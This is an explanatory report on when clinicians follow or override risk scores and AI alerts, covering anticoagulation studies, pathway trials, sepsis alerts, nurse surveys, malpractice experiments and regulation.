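The most relevant study of actual treatment choices concerns the woman's own condition, atrial fibrillation. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2022) examined how nearly 5,800 physicians in the US Veterans Health Administration treated 113,000 newly diagnosed patients between 2002 and 2013. The main drug was warfarin, and guidelines recommended basing the treatment decision on the CHADS2 score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke.

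The researchers took the first mention of the score in a physician's notes as the date the physician became aware of it. Before that date, physicians prescribed an anticoagulant to about half of their patients, almost regardless of the score. Afterwards, the prescribing rate fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-risk patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-risk patients. Physicians who knew about the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

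To assess how those departures affected patients, the researchers estimated how much warfarin would have helped each one. They used individual patient data from eight randomised trials and a causal forest, the type of algorithm that Inoue's group applied to blood pressure treatment. They estimated that warfarin prevents about six strokes a year per 100 patients at the 90th percentile of benefit and three at the 10th. They then applied these estimates to the veterans and calculated what would have happened under different rules.

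| Who gets the drug, per 10,000 patients | Strokes prevented in a year | Bleeds caused in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The half whom physicians actually treated | 202 | 93 |
| The same number, chosen strictly by CHADS2 | 230 | 93 |
| The same number, chosen by estimated stroke benefit | 247 | 93 |
| Everyone | 409 | 187 |

Physicians treated 49.8% of patients and prevented 49.4% of the preventable strokes, about the share they would have prevented by choosing the same number of patients at random. Strict use of CHADS2 would have prevented 14% more strokes, and the rule based on estimated benefit 22% more. The first version of *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) had estimated the gain from stricter adherence at 24%. Making every physician aware of CHADS2 but leaving them free to ignore it would have increased the number of strokes prevented per bleed by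 only 1%.

Abaluck and colleagues found little sign that physicians knew something useful that the algorithm didn't. In the trials, the kinds of patient whom physicians tended to treat did not benefit more than the algorithm predicted. Falls, dizziness, liver disease, earlier bleeds and many other items in the record explained very little about who got the drug. Physicians did avoid treating frail patients, but even among patients with a similar risk of dying, a better rule would have prevented 19% more strokes per bleed. The researchers also cite an older survey in which physicians made large mistakes about the risk of bleeding, and their opinion of warfarin's benefits was unrelated to whether they recommended it. On this evidence, the case for stricter rules looked strong.

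### The same patients under a different assumption

By February 2025 the team had largely reversed its conclusion. *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025) argues that strict adherence to CHADS2 may be worse for patients than choosing at random whom to treat. The team reversed its conclusion because it had changed its mind about bleeding, not because it had discovered that physicians were wiser than it thought.

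The 2022 version assumed that warfarin causes the same number of extra bleeds in everybody, 1.8 a year per 100 patients, because the trials contained no reliable evidence of a difference. But the trials had only about 4,700 patients, and their average bleeding risk without the drug was 2.7%, compared with 5.0% for the veterans. The veterans with the most to gain from stroke prevention also tended to have the highest risk of bleeding. If warfarin multiplies that risk, following CHADS2 means giving warfarin to many of the patients it harms most.

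Two hypothetical patients show how much this matters. Like the woman, both think a bleed is twice as bad as a stroke. The drug would prevent six strokes per 100 patients like P, whose bleeding risk without it is 8%. It would prevent three strokes per 100 patients like Q, whose bleeding risk without it is 2%.

| Assumption about the drug | Extra bleeds per 100, P | Extra bleeds per 100, Q | Net result for P, in strokes | Net result for Q, in strokes |
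|---|---|---|---|---|
| It adds the same number of bleeds for everyone | 1.8 | 1.8 | gain of 2.4 | loss of 0.6 |
| It adds bleeds in proportion to existing risk | 2.9 | 0.7 | gain of 0.2 | gain of 1.6 |

A doctor who treats Q and not P has made two mistakes under the first assumption but, under the second, has treated the patient who gains more.

The trials can't show which assumption is right. Across them, the drug's effect on bleeding rose by 0.30 percentage points for each extra point of underlying risk, but the standard error was 0.42, so the true figure could be zero or more than one. The researchers therefore calculated the results under both assumptions. No physician does better than strict CHADS2 if extra bleeds are unrelated to the benefit, but more than 90% do if extra bleeds are proportional to existing risk.

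When the researchers judged each approach under whichever assumption made it look worse, more than 90% of physicians again beat CHADS2. They also designed a rule to do as well as possible under whichever assumption was worse for it. The patients it selects for the drug have the same average bleeding risk as patients overall, so it can't give the drug disproportionately to people who are likely to bleed.

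Another of their rules ranks patients by how likely physicians as a group are to treat them. In an abstract of *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, Chan reports that this "wisdom of the crowds" does better than strict adherence to known guidelines. This counts against Meehl less than it might seem to, because the ranking, like Goldberg's formulas, keeps what physicians have in common and removes their inconsistency. The result supports the view that physicians collectively notice the risk of bleeding, which CHADS2 leaves out, but it doesn't show that any particular doctor's hunch is right.

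The later analysis is more convincing on this point because it describes what the trials can't show, but it doesn't prove that departures help patients either. In *Improving Clinical Guidelines and Decisions under Uncertainty*, the economist Manski attributes such limited knowledge to both imperfect clinical judgement and questionable methods in the research behind evidence-based medicine. If both the judgement and the research are unreliable, a hospital can't assume that either is right when it decides how much freedom to give doctors.

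### What the study assumes about preferences

Both versions treat every patient as if they minded a bleed equally. In the 2025 version, the value of treating a patient is:

strokes prevented − β × bleeds caused

Here β is how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke, like w in the earlier sections, but all 113,000 people have the same β. The 2022 version avoids choosing a value for β by comparing rules that cause the same number of bleeds, but its result still doesn't depend on which people have the bleeds and which have the strokes.

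Good care could look random when it follows patients' preferences. Suppose every physician asked each patient how they weighed bleeds against strokes and followed the answer, and the answers were unrelated to how much the drug would help. Half the patients might take the drug, and it would be no more likely to prevent a stroke in them than in the rest. The result would be close to the 49.8% and 49.4% that the researchers observed, even though every patient had the treatment they preferred.

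Patients' preferences probably don't explain most of the departures. Treating everyone would prevent 409 strokes and cause 187 bleeds, so under the constant-bleeding assumption an average patient should refuse only if a bleed is more than 2.2 times as bad as a stroke. The Japanese patients in the experiment described earlier rated a bleed about 0.4 times as bad. Patients like the woman exist, but it is hard to believe that they made up half of the veterans. Physicians also differed widely in how often they prescribed the drug, which suggests habit more than patients' wishes. Preferences could still explain some departures, but we can't tell from the study which ones.

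Research on the drugs themselves has a similar gap. Shoji, Gouda and colleagues write in *Patient-centered evaluation of anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation* that earlier analyses of trials comparing newer anticoagulants with warfarin did not routinely consider patients' preferences.

### Risk information with and without a pathway

The veterans' alternative treatments were all simulated. A more direct test is to give clinicians a score and measure their patients' outcomes. Nobody seems to have done this for the woman's condition. Saito, Tateishi and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* that CHADS2-type scores are among the most successful in everyday practice, but that no one has tested whether prescribing by them improves outcomes compared with using no score. Researchers have run such trials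 for other conditions.

Two large trials gave clinicians a prognosis but no recommended treatment. SUPPORT (1995) randomly assigned groups of physicians treating seriously ill patients at five US teaching hospitals. Physicians in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chance of surviving up to six months. A specially trained nurse also talked to patients and families about their wishes and passed these on to the physicians, so SUPPORT didn't test risk information alone. REVEAL-HF (2022) tested a simpler intervention, an alert that showed clinicians at four hospitals in a Connecticut health system the chance that a patient with heart failure would die within a year.

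Two other trials attached a plan to the score. The HEART Pathway trial (2015) combined a risk score with two blood tests, taken three hours apart, to identify emergency patients with chest pain who could go home early without further heart tests. COACH, which Lee, Straus and colleagues (2023) reported in *Trial of an Intervention to Improve Acute Heart Failure Outcomes*, included people who came to emergency departments in Ontario with acute heart failure. Its score used 11 facts, such as age, blood pressure and oxygen level, to estimate the risk of death within 30 days. The plan was to admit high-risk patients and send low-risk patients home early with standardised follow-up care within three days, but clinicians could decide otherwise.

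| Trial | Patients | Main results with the score, compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | 4,804 | No improvement in any of five targets, including the timing of do-not-resuscitate orders, days in intensive care before death, and pain |
| REVEAL-HF | 3,124 | 38.9% died within a year or returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 39.3% |
| HEART Pathway | 282 | 39.7% went home early, compared with 18.4%; 56.7% had further heart tests, compared with 68.8% |
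| COACH | 5,452 | 12.1% died or went into hospital for heart or circulatory disease within 30 days, compared with 14.5% |

COACH used a stepped-wedge design, in which all ten hospitals started with usual care and switched to the pathway on staggered dates, in random order. Because more of the pathway patients arrived later in the trial, the researchers had to adjust for other changes over time. After adjustment, the rate of death or cardiovascular admission was 12% lower with the pathway within 30 days (hazard ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.99) and 5% lower within 20 months (0.95, 0.92 to 0.99).

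A score may help patients only when it comes with a pathway, but having a pathway clearly doesn't guarantee a benefit. The lack of a pathway could explain REVEAL-HF's result, since a clinician who learns that a patient has a 30% chance of dying within the year may already be giving every useful drug. COACH also provided prompt follow-up care, which may have helped patients whatever their score. The trial tested the score and the care together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the score. Saito and colleagues contrast COACH with AGRIS and UKGRIS, two trials of the GRACE score for heart attacks and unstable angina. Guidelines link a GRACE score above 140 to an invasive procedure within 24 hours, yet using the score didn't improve patients' outcomes in either trial.

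These trials provide little information about departures. Clinicians in SUPPORT and REVEAL-HF received no treatment recommendations to depart from. Mahler and colleagues later analyzed the HEART Pathway trial and found departures for 28 of the 141 patients in the pathway group (20%). Nineteen patients had tests that the pathway would have avoided, and nine did not have tests it called for. These are too few patients to show which departures were wise.

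When Lee presented COACH, the cardiologist Harriette Van Spall said that the effect on who was admitted or sent home "will add useful insights" into how the approach worked, MDedge News reported. That effect matters here because the overall result combines patients whose clinicians followed the pathway with patients whose clinicians didn't. Even with a benefit on average, departures from the pathway could still have helped some patients and left others worse off.

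### After clinicians accept or reject AI advice

Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied a machine-learning alert for sepsis at five US hospitals, using data from 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than among the rest.

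The alert may have saved those lives by prompting earlier treatment. But clinicians can also confirm an alert quickly when the patient has obvious sepsis and the ward is quiet. Patients whose symptoms were confusing, or whose clinicians were overstretched, may have done worse with or without the software. The study therefore can't show that clinicians who disagreed with the alert were wrong, and many who didn't confirm it quickly may simply have opened it late.

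Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in primary care, at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. They studied AI Consult, a program built on a language model from OpenAI, which was a partner in the project. The program checked the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a likely serious error. The clinician could change the plan or keep it. Across 39,849 visits, the researchers compared clinicians who saw the signals with clinicians who didn't. Independent physicians who rated a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the program. Because this comparison measures the effect of having the program, it doesn't quite show whether patients are better off when clinicians follow the signals or depart from them.

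This is good evidence that optional advice can improve decisions in ordinary care. The evidence that it made patients feel better is weaker. When the clinics contacted patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison also didn't separate plans that clinicians changed after a red signal from plans they kept. A clinician who ignores a red signal because the patient can't afford the recommended test may be giving the best care available, but a physician who reads only the notes could mark that decision as an error.

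### Why departures are hard to evaluate

The obvious comparison, between patients whose clinicians followed the advice and patients whose clinicians didn't, gives an almost certainly false answer for anticoagulants. Randomised trials show that these drugs prevent strokes. Yet among the veterans with no earlier stroke, those who took an anticoagulant had slightly more strokes than those who didn't, even after Abaluck and colleagues adjusted for many other conditions. The likely explanation is that physicians gave the drug to patients they expected to have a stroke, for reasons that weren't fully recorded.

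The same problem makes newer results hard to interpret. In *Among Older Adults With Atrial Fibrillation, First Anticoagulant Prescription Is Not Associated*, a conference abstract on a nationwide study, Lusk, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) link a first anticoagulant prescription to more major bleeding but not to fewer strokes. The drugs may do less for older people than for trial participants, which would justify many departures from the score. Or doctors may have prescribed them to the people most at risk. Without random assignment, it is difficult to rule out either explanation.

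The bias can also make departures from the score look more harmful than they are. Physicians often withhold anticoagulants from frail patients, who are more likely to die soon of something else, so more deaths would follow departures even if the drug could not have saved anyone. Adjusting for frailty helps only to the extent that someone recorded it, and records of even basic outcomes may be wrong. When Abaluck and colleagues checked records at one veterans' hospital, 40% of the patients whose codes indicated a current stroke had only had one in the past.

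Reviewing bad outcomes one by one doesn't show whether patients are better off when clinicians follow the score, because nobody can see what would have happened to the same patient under the other option. The doctor also seems more to blame for a stroke after departing from the score than for a bleed after following it, which looks like bad luck.

Leaving out the drug for the same woman could count as following one version of the score and departing from the next. She is 71 and has high blood pressure, so she scores 1 on CHADS2. She scores 3 on its successor, CHA2DS2-VASc, which adds a point for being 65 to 74 and another for being female. The 2024 European guidelines removed the point for sex, which lowers her score to 2.

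Her preferences create a different kind of error, which better data on strokes wouldn't correct. If 100 women like her decline the drug, a hospital that counts only strokes will record 100 poor decisions. A hospital that also counts bleeds but applies its own weights will still record a loss, even though the women are slightly better off by theirs. Researchers have to know how the patients weighed strokes against bleeds before they can say whether the departures failed. The doctor must have recorded those weights before anyone knew the outcome, because otherwise a doctor can explain away a stroke by saying that the patient would have wanted to take the risk.

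### A trial that could separate good departures from bad ones

Randomly assigning clinics to have the software or not, as in the trials above, shows whether the software helps overall. To evaluate departures, researchers would also have to randomise at the moment of disagreement. For anticoagulants, the trial could work like this:

1. **Preferences.** A nurse explains the risks to the patient and asks how bad a major bleed would be compared with a stroke. The nurse doesn't know what the software recommends.
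2. **Plan.** The doctor enters a treatment plan before seeing the recommendation, then sees it and either keeps or changes the plan. A doctor who departs from the recommendation gives a reason.
3. **Settled wishes.** A patient who clearly prefers one treatment gets it. The researchers follow her but don't randomise her.
4. **Real disagreement.** If the doctor and the software disagree, the patient would accept either option and neither is plainly dangerous, a computer chooses between them by chance, with her consent.
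5. **Outcomes.** For at least a year, researchers count strokes, major bleeds and deaths. They add them up twice, once with the hospital's weights and once with each patient's own.

In the fourth step, chance alone decides which similar patients get the doctor's choice and which get the software's, a comparison that ordinary records lack. If patients do better with the doctor's choice, the doctors knew something useful. Sorting the results by the doctors' reasons for departing from the score could show, for example, that departures because of recent falls help patients while departures because of a general dislike of guidelines harm them.

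For patients with settled wishes, the measure should instead be whether the treatment they received fits the weights they gave the nurse, and whether they still think it fits a year later. A trial could randomly assign clinics to an easy override or one that requires a colleague's agreement. Requiring agreement should lead to fewer strokes and bleeds if it prevents mistakes. But if it mostly discourages doctors from acting on patients' wishes, more of those patients will end up on a drug they didn't want.

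Such a trial would be large but possible. Suppose the drug lowers stroke risk from 3% to 1.2% a year among patients whose doctors would depart from the software's recommendation. About 1,000 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If doctors depart for one patient in five, and half of those patients are eligible and agree to take part, the clinics would have to screen about 20,000 people to find the 2,000 they need. Patients who agree to have their treatment chosen at random may differ from those who refuse, so the result would apply best to patients without strong views about which treatment they get.

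No realistic trial could detect the difference between the options for patients as close to the threshold as the woman. By her own weighting, the options differ by 0.2 strokes per 100 patients a year, and a trial would need more than 300,000 people in each group to detect that. The hospital has very little reason to overrule her over a difference that small.

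## Why do clinicians follow a score they disagree with?

The hospital has little reason to object if the woman's doctor leaves out the anticoagulant, but clinicians don't always feel that free. In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported the case of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, and she was sure it was wrong because the algorithm hadn't allowed for his leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review, which summarised the article, Beebe said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol after a sepsis alert. She needed a physician's approval to override it and believed she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew blood, which could expose the patient to infection and add to his costs, and the test came back negative.

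UC Davis replied that it recommends but does not require its protocols, including blood tests after a sepsis alert. It said nurses don't face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care", and that a nurse who strongly disagrees should use her judgement and contact the physician.

Both accounts could be accurate. Even in the hospital's version, Beebe could follow the protocol without asking anyone but was supposed to call a physician if she disagreed. A busy nurse may well experience such a recommendation as a rule. The negative result doesn't prove that skipping the test would have been right. Leukaemia can distort the blood counts that sepsis algorithms often use, but it also makes patients more prone to infection.

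Scientific American's 2026 article *AI enters the exam room* describes a Nevada nurse, Adam Hart, who refused to follow a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told him to give her intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and warned that her kidneys couldn't cope with the fluid, which might flood her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction. Hart's objection changed the treatment only after a physician, who had more authority than either nurse, happened to overhear them. The physician ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

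### How many nurses feel free to disagree?

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed 1,042 nurses. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 24% of them, about 250 nurses, said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of that group, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% said they couldn't override it. That last group was only about 78 nurses, or 7% of everyone surveyed.

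The union also has an interest in the answer. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes it as one of the earliest and most forceful labour voices against AI in its members' workplaces, and Beebe is a union representative. In a later survey of over 2,300 members, National Nurses United found that 40% of nurses whose hospitals used scores to predict outcomes or complications couldn't modify those scores. This doesn't show that they had to follow the scores. The woman's doctor can't change the 3% on the screen either, but can still decide not to prescribe the drug.

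TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that only 38% of nurses felt safe overriding AI in an August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a market research firm. If these nurses were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 31% to 45%. But nurses with a grievance may have been more willing to answer.

Surveys unconnected to the union covered slightly different questions. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists (32%) worried about their legal position when they overrode the software. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports that 60% of nurses whose workplaces use AI said their employer hadn't trained them adequately. A nurse who doesn't know when a tool tends to fail will find it hard to argue with a charge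 nurse who trusts it.

All these surveys measured how free clinicians feel to disagree with a score. This matters because a nurse who expects to be punished for overriding a score is likely to follow it, even where policy allows overrides. But none of the surveys measured how often clinicians acted against their own judgement, or whether patients were worse off when they did.

### Permission, targets and time

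A doctor who disagrees with a recommendation can usually order something else, but a nurse may first need to persuade a doctor, who may be asleep, in surgery or new to the patient. This requirement has a purpose, since the doctor may know something the nurse doesn't. But if nurses have to call a doctor only when they disagree with the recommendation, they will tend to follow it unless they are very sure it is wrong.

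Quality measures add to the pressure. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older people, tracks how often hospitals complete a set of steps for patients with severe sepsis, including blood tests and antibiotics within a few hours. Beebe's patient didn't have sepsis, so skipping his test wouldn't have counted against the hospital. But a hospital that wants good figures has a reason to make staff act on every alert. If it also measures how many alerts lead to a blood test, a nurse who rightly skips the test lowers the figure as much as one who forgets it.

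Software can link such figures to individuals. In the small Black Book survey, 71% of nurses said managers could trace activities to a particular nurse, and 51% said their hospital used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching. The survey also found that 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58% spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff. About half had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of their work to avoid negative flags. A third said they had become less willing to report a near miss, which would leave the hospital with less information about its mistakes.

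Following a bad alert takes time too. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, yet hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate each one. In the union's magazine, National Nurses United (2024) quotes him as saying he could spend close to an hour on false alerts, because he had to call the physician and both of them then wrote a report. Kaiser says that decisions remain with care teams. That can be true of treatment decisions even if nurses must spend time evaluating every alert.

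Some nurses follow a score because they have stopped questioning it. Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse who trains others and is a union vice president, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. This resembles automation bias more than obedience. A log can't show whether a nurse who followed an alert agreed with it or had given up arguing.

### Malpractice and the standard of care

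To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances, and that this caused an injury. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, applied this test to eight scenarios that varied by whether the software recommended standard care, whether its advice was right, and whether the doctor followed it. Under the law as they read it, the doctor is liable only if the patient receives nonstandard care and is injured as a result. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that they concluded the legally safest use of AI was as a "confirmatory tool". A doctor who uses it only that way gives up much of the benefit of software that sometimes recommends better care than standard practice.

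American juries often decide what counts as reasonable care, so Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether laypeople would agree with this analysis in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of 1,356, having excluded the rest mostly for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to advise on chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

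Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases.

| Software's advice | Doctor's response | Liable if the patient is injured? (Price and colleagues) | Average rating, US adults (Tobia and colleagues) | Average rating, US adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | Average rating, German physicians (Tacconelli and colleagues) |
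|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Accepts | No | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard care | Rejects | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard care | Accepts | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | About 6.1 |
| Nonstandard care | Rejects | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

Both groups of US adults judged doctors most harshly when they were advised to give standard care and rejected that advice, as the legal analysis predicts. The analysis also implies that a doctor who rejects nonstandard advice and gives the usual treatment should be safe. But in the first experiment these doctors got slightly lower ratings than doctors who followed the software, and in the second the difference was too small to matter. Participants seem to have given doctors credit both for standard care and for following the software.

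The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in the first experiment to 0.7 in the second. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but the second experiment also worded its question differently and put more emphasis on the lawsuit, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that German physicians also weighed both whether the advice was standard and whether a colleague accepted it, but their data fit at least as well with a simple preference for colleagues who followed the software. The physicians rated acceptance about equally whether the advice was standard or not, and the interaction between the two factors was not significant.

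A second line of research looks at diagnosis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly divided the participants among five versions of the cases. In the brain bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

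Telling jurors about the software's mistakes helped the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third once jurors knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Bernstein says people who know AI makes errors also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

If a radiologist overrules the software 50 times and is wrong once, any jury trial will be about that one case, because nobody sues over a false alarm that was correctly dismissed. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this gives radiologists a reason not to disagree with the software, and that patients then face further scans, tests and anxiety.

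### When is it legally safer to depart from a score?

The experiments measure how people judge a doctor after a patient has been harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the harm is. Suppose that 1% of harmed patients win a case against a doctor who followed the software, and 2% win against a doctor who didn't. Suppose also that the doctor has good reason to think the recommended drug has a 20% chance of harming the patient, compared with 5% for the alternative. The risk of losing a case is then 0.2% for following the advice and 0.1% for rejecting it, so rejecting it is legally safer even though jurors judge that choice more harshly.

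The woman's case is different because the options are so close. With the drug, 3.2 of 100 patients like her have a stroke or a major bleed each year, and without it 4 do. By her own weighting, she is slightly better off without the drug. But using the same invented percentages, her doctor's risk of a lawsuit is two and a half times as high without it (0.08%) as with it (0.032%). Fear of a lawsuit therefore has the most influence on close decisions, where the patient's preferences should also count most.

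The jurors in these experiments judged doctors who had overruled the software on their own authority. None of the experiments included a patient who understood the options and refused the recommended treatment. A doctor who respects an informed refusal should be in a better legal position, because good care includes offering the standard treatment and accepting the patient's answer. But the doctor may have to show in court that they discussed the options with the patient and that the patient refused.

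Clinicians have few court decisions to guide them so far. Price and colleagues found essentially no case law on medical AI in 2019, and Tacconelli and colleagues still describe a lack of real negligence cases in September 2026. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and the rest can take years. The standard of care may also change. In focus groups reported by Medical Economics (2025), 18 American and European surgeons generally didn't see AI as part of the standard of care, but many expected it to become so. If it does, rejecting an AI recommendation will become harder to defend.

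Nurses have even less evidence to guide them, since all these experiments were about doctors. HIT Consultant, writing about a 2026 American Nurses Association report, calls the division of liability between the nurse, the institution and the developer "dangerously ambiguous" and warns that nurses could put their licences at risk. A nurse in Beebe's position might reasonably decide that going ahead with a blood test is safer for her than arguing against it.

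### Does writing down a reason help?

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint that follows up on the brain bleed study, reports how 282 participants judged a radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read the scan without AI and then again with the AI's result, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient.

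In both versions, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same brain damage. Jurors may have been more forgiving because two readings look more careful, or because the first one showed that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion. The experiment can't separate these explanations. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI also misses the problem.

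No experiment has tested whether writing down a reason helps, but on the second reading it might, because a note made at the time is evidence that the clinician considered the advice and had grounds for rejecting it. One psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" The woman's doctor could answer with a short note: "Explained yearly risk of stroke and bleeding with and without the drug. Patient prefers to avoid bleeding. Offered heart device. Review in six months."

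A note such as "Alert not useful" can also damage the doctor's defence, because it proves that the doctor saw the warning but gives no medical reason for ignoring it. The software usually logs that the alert appeared and that somebody dismissed it, so a doctor who writes nothing, as some may prefer, still has the warning on record but no explanation. The override screen suggested for the woman's doctor would produce a usable record in a few seconds, provided that doctors who accept the recommendation also record the patient's preference. Otherwise a missing note could look like negligence when a doctor overrides the recommendation and normal practice when a doctor accepts it.

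### What managers can say in reply

Managers have a serious argument for uniform rules. When two similar patients get different care and nobody can say why, one of them probably got worse treatment. The veterans' physicians who prescribed anticoagulants to about half their patients, almost regardless of stroke risk, were not all responding to subtle differences between patients. Delay can also kill, and CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* notes that a patient's chance of surviving sepsis falls with every hour it goes untreated.

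The threshold formula shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that failing to test a patient who has sepsis is 50 times as bad as a needless blood test. The test is then worthwhile whenever the probability of sepsis is above 1/(50 + 1), or about 2%, so a nurse should draw blood unless she is more than 98% sure the patient doesn't have sepsis. Beebe may have been that sure, but a hospital can't base its policy on every nurse being right 98% of the time.

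The same alert can lead to steps that do much more harm than a blood draw. If giving fluids to a dialysis patient who doesn't need them is half as bad as withholding them from one who does, the threshold is 1/(2 + 1), or 33%. A hospital could therefore expect nurses to draw blood after nearly every alert but let any nurse hold the fluids until a physician has seen the patient. This rule would have made Hart's patient safer, and managers would lose very little of the protection they want.

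The benefit of responding uniformly to an alert also depends on how accurate the alert is. The union's magazine cites an evaluation in which a widely used sepsis program missed over 67% of cases. Epic, which makes such a program, says its model improved outcomes in clinical settings and that a newer version performs better. If staff learn that the alert is what counts, they may be slower to act when it misses a patient.

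### What a hospital can change

The easiest change is to put the policy where clinicians will see it. If a blood test is "recommended but not required", as UC Davis says, the alert can include those words and the name of the person to call. The hospital also needs a time limit after which an unanswered call goes to someone else. The union wants clinicians to have the right to override AI, when clinically appropriate, without the threat of discipline. Some legislators have proposed bills against retaliation, but a hospital can promise this protection without waiting for a law.

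When hospitals measure compliance, they should count justified exceptions separately from oversights. Suppose 100 alerts lead to 80 blood tests, and reviewers agree that 15 of the other 20 patients didn't need one. The hospital should investigate five omissions, not 20. Clinicians could abuse this by giving an excuse for every omission, so reviewers should check a sample of the reasons against what happened to the patients. This approach is also a fair answer to the worry about unexplained variation, because clinicians would have to explain the variation but not eliminate it.

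Hospitals can also test a tool before holding staff accountable for following it. Beebe and her colleagues had doubts about BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis introduced in 2023 to monitor vital signs, because its alerts were vague. The hospital ran it alongside its existing monitors for about a year and dropped it after finding no clear advantage. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed a tool to predict bedsores. Scientific American reports that many staff use it, partly because she trains her colleagues herself.

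Legal responsibility is harder to shift away from individual clinicians. In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2023) propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that happen within them, or making developers liable if they withhold the information hospitals need to monitor the software. This could make clinicians less afraid to disagree with a score. It could also lead hospitals to require strict compliance, since they may find that easier to defend in court than a clinician's judgement.

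Another approach is to include nurses' judgement in the software's inputs. A team at Columbia University developed CONCERN, a program that estimates a patient's risk partly from how often nurses check on the patient and from notes such as "seems off". Early results suggest that it can warn of deterioration 5 to 26 hours sooner than traditional methods. But it depends on nurses recording what they see when they see it. About half of the nurses in the Black Book survey had changed when they documented or the order of their work to avoid negative flags. If nurses do that, the records that a program like this learns from will reflect the flags instead of the nurses' concerns.

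## What do laws and regulators require?

A hospital can break its promise not to punish nurses who override an alert. Several laws and regulations now cover software that advises clinicians. Most bind either the developer, who decides what the software shows, or the hospital, which decides how staff must use it. The clinician's own decisions remain mainly a matter for malpractice law.

| Rule | Whom it mainly binds | Status |
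|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support (US) | Developers | Current version dates from January 2026 |
| Federal transparency rule (US) | Developers of certified record systems | In force since January 2025, but the government has proposed dropping it |
| Federal discrimination rule (US) | Hospitals and others that receive federal health funding | In force since May 2025 |
| AB 1979 (California) | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | In force from 1 January 2027 |
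| AB 2575 (California) | Employers, plus developers and hospitals in lawsuits | Vetoed on 30 September 2026 |
| Right to Override Act (US) | Healthcare employers | A bill in Congress |
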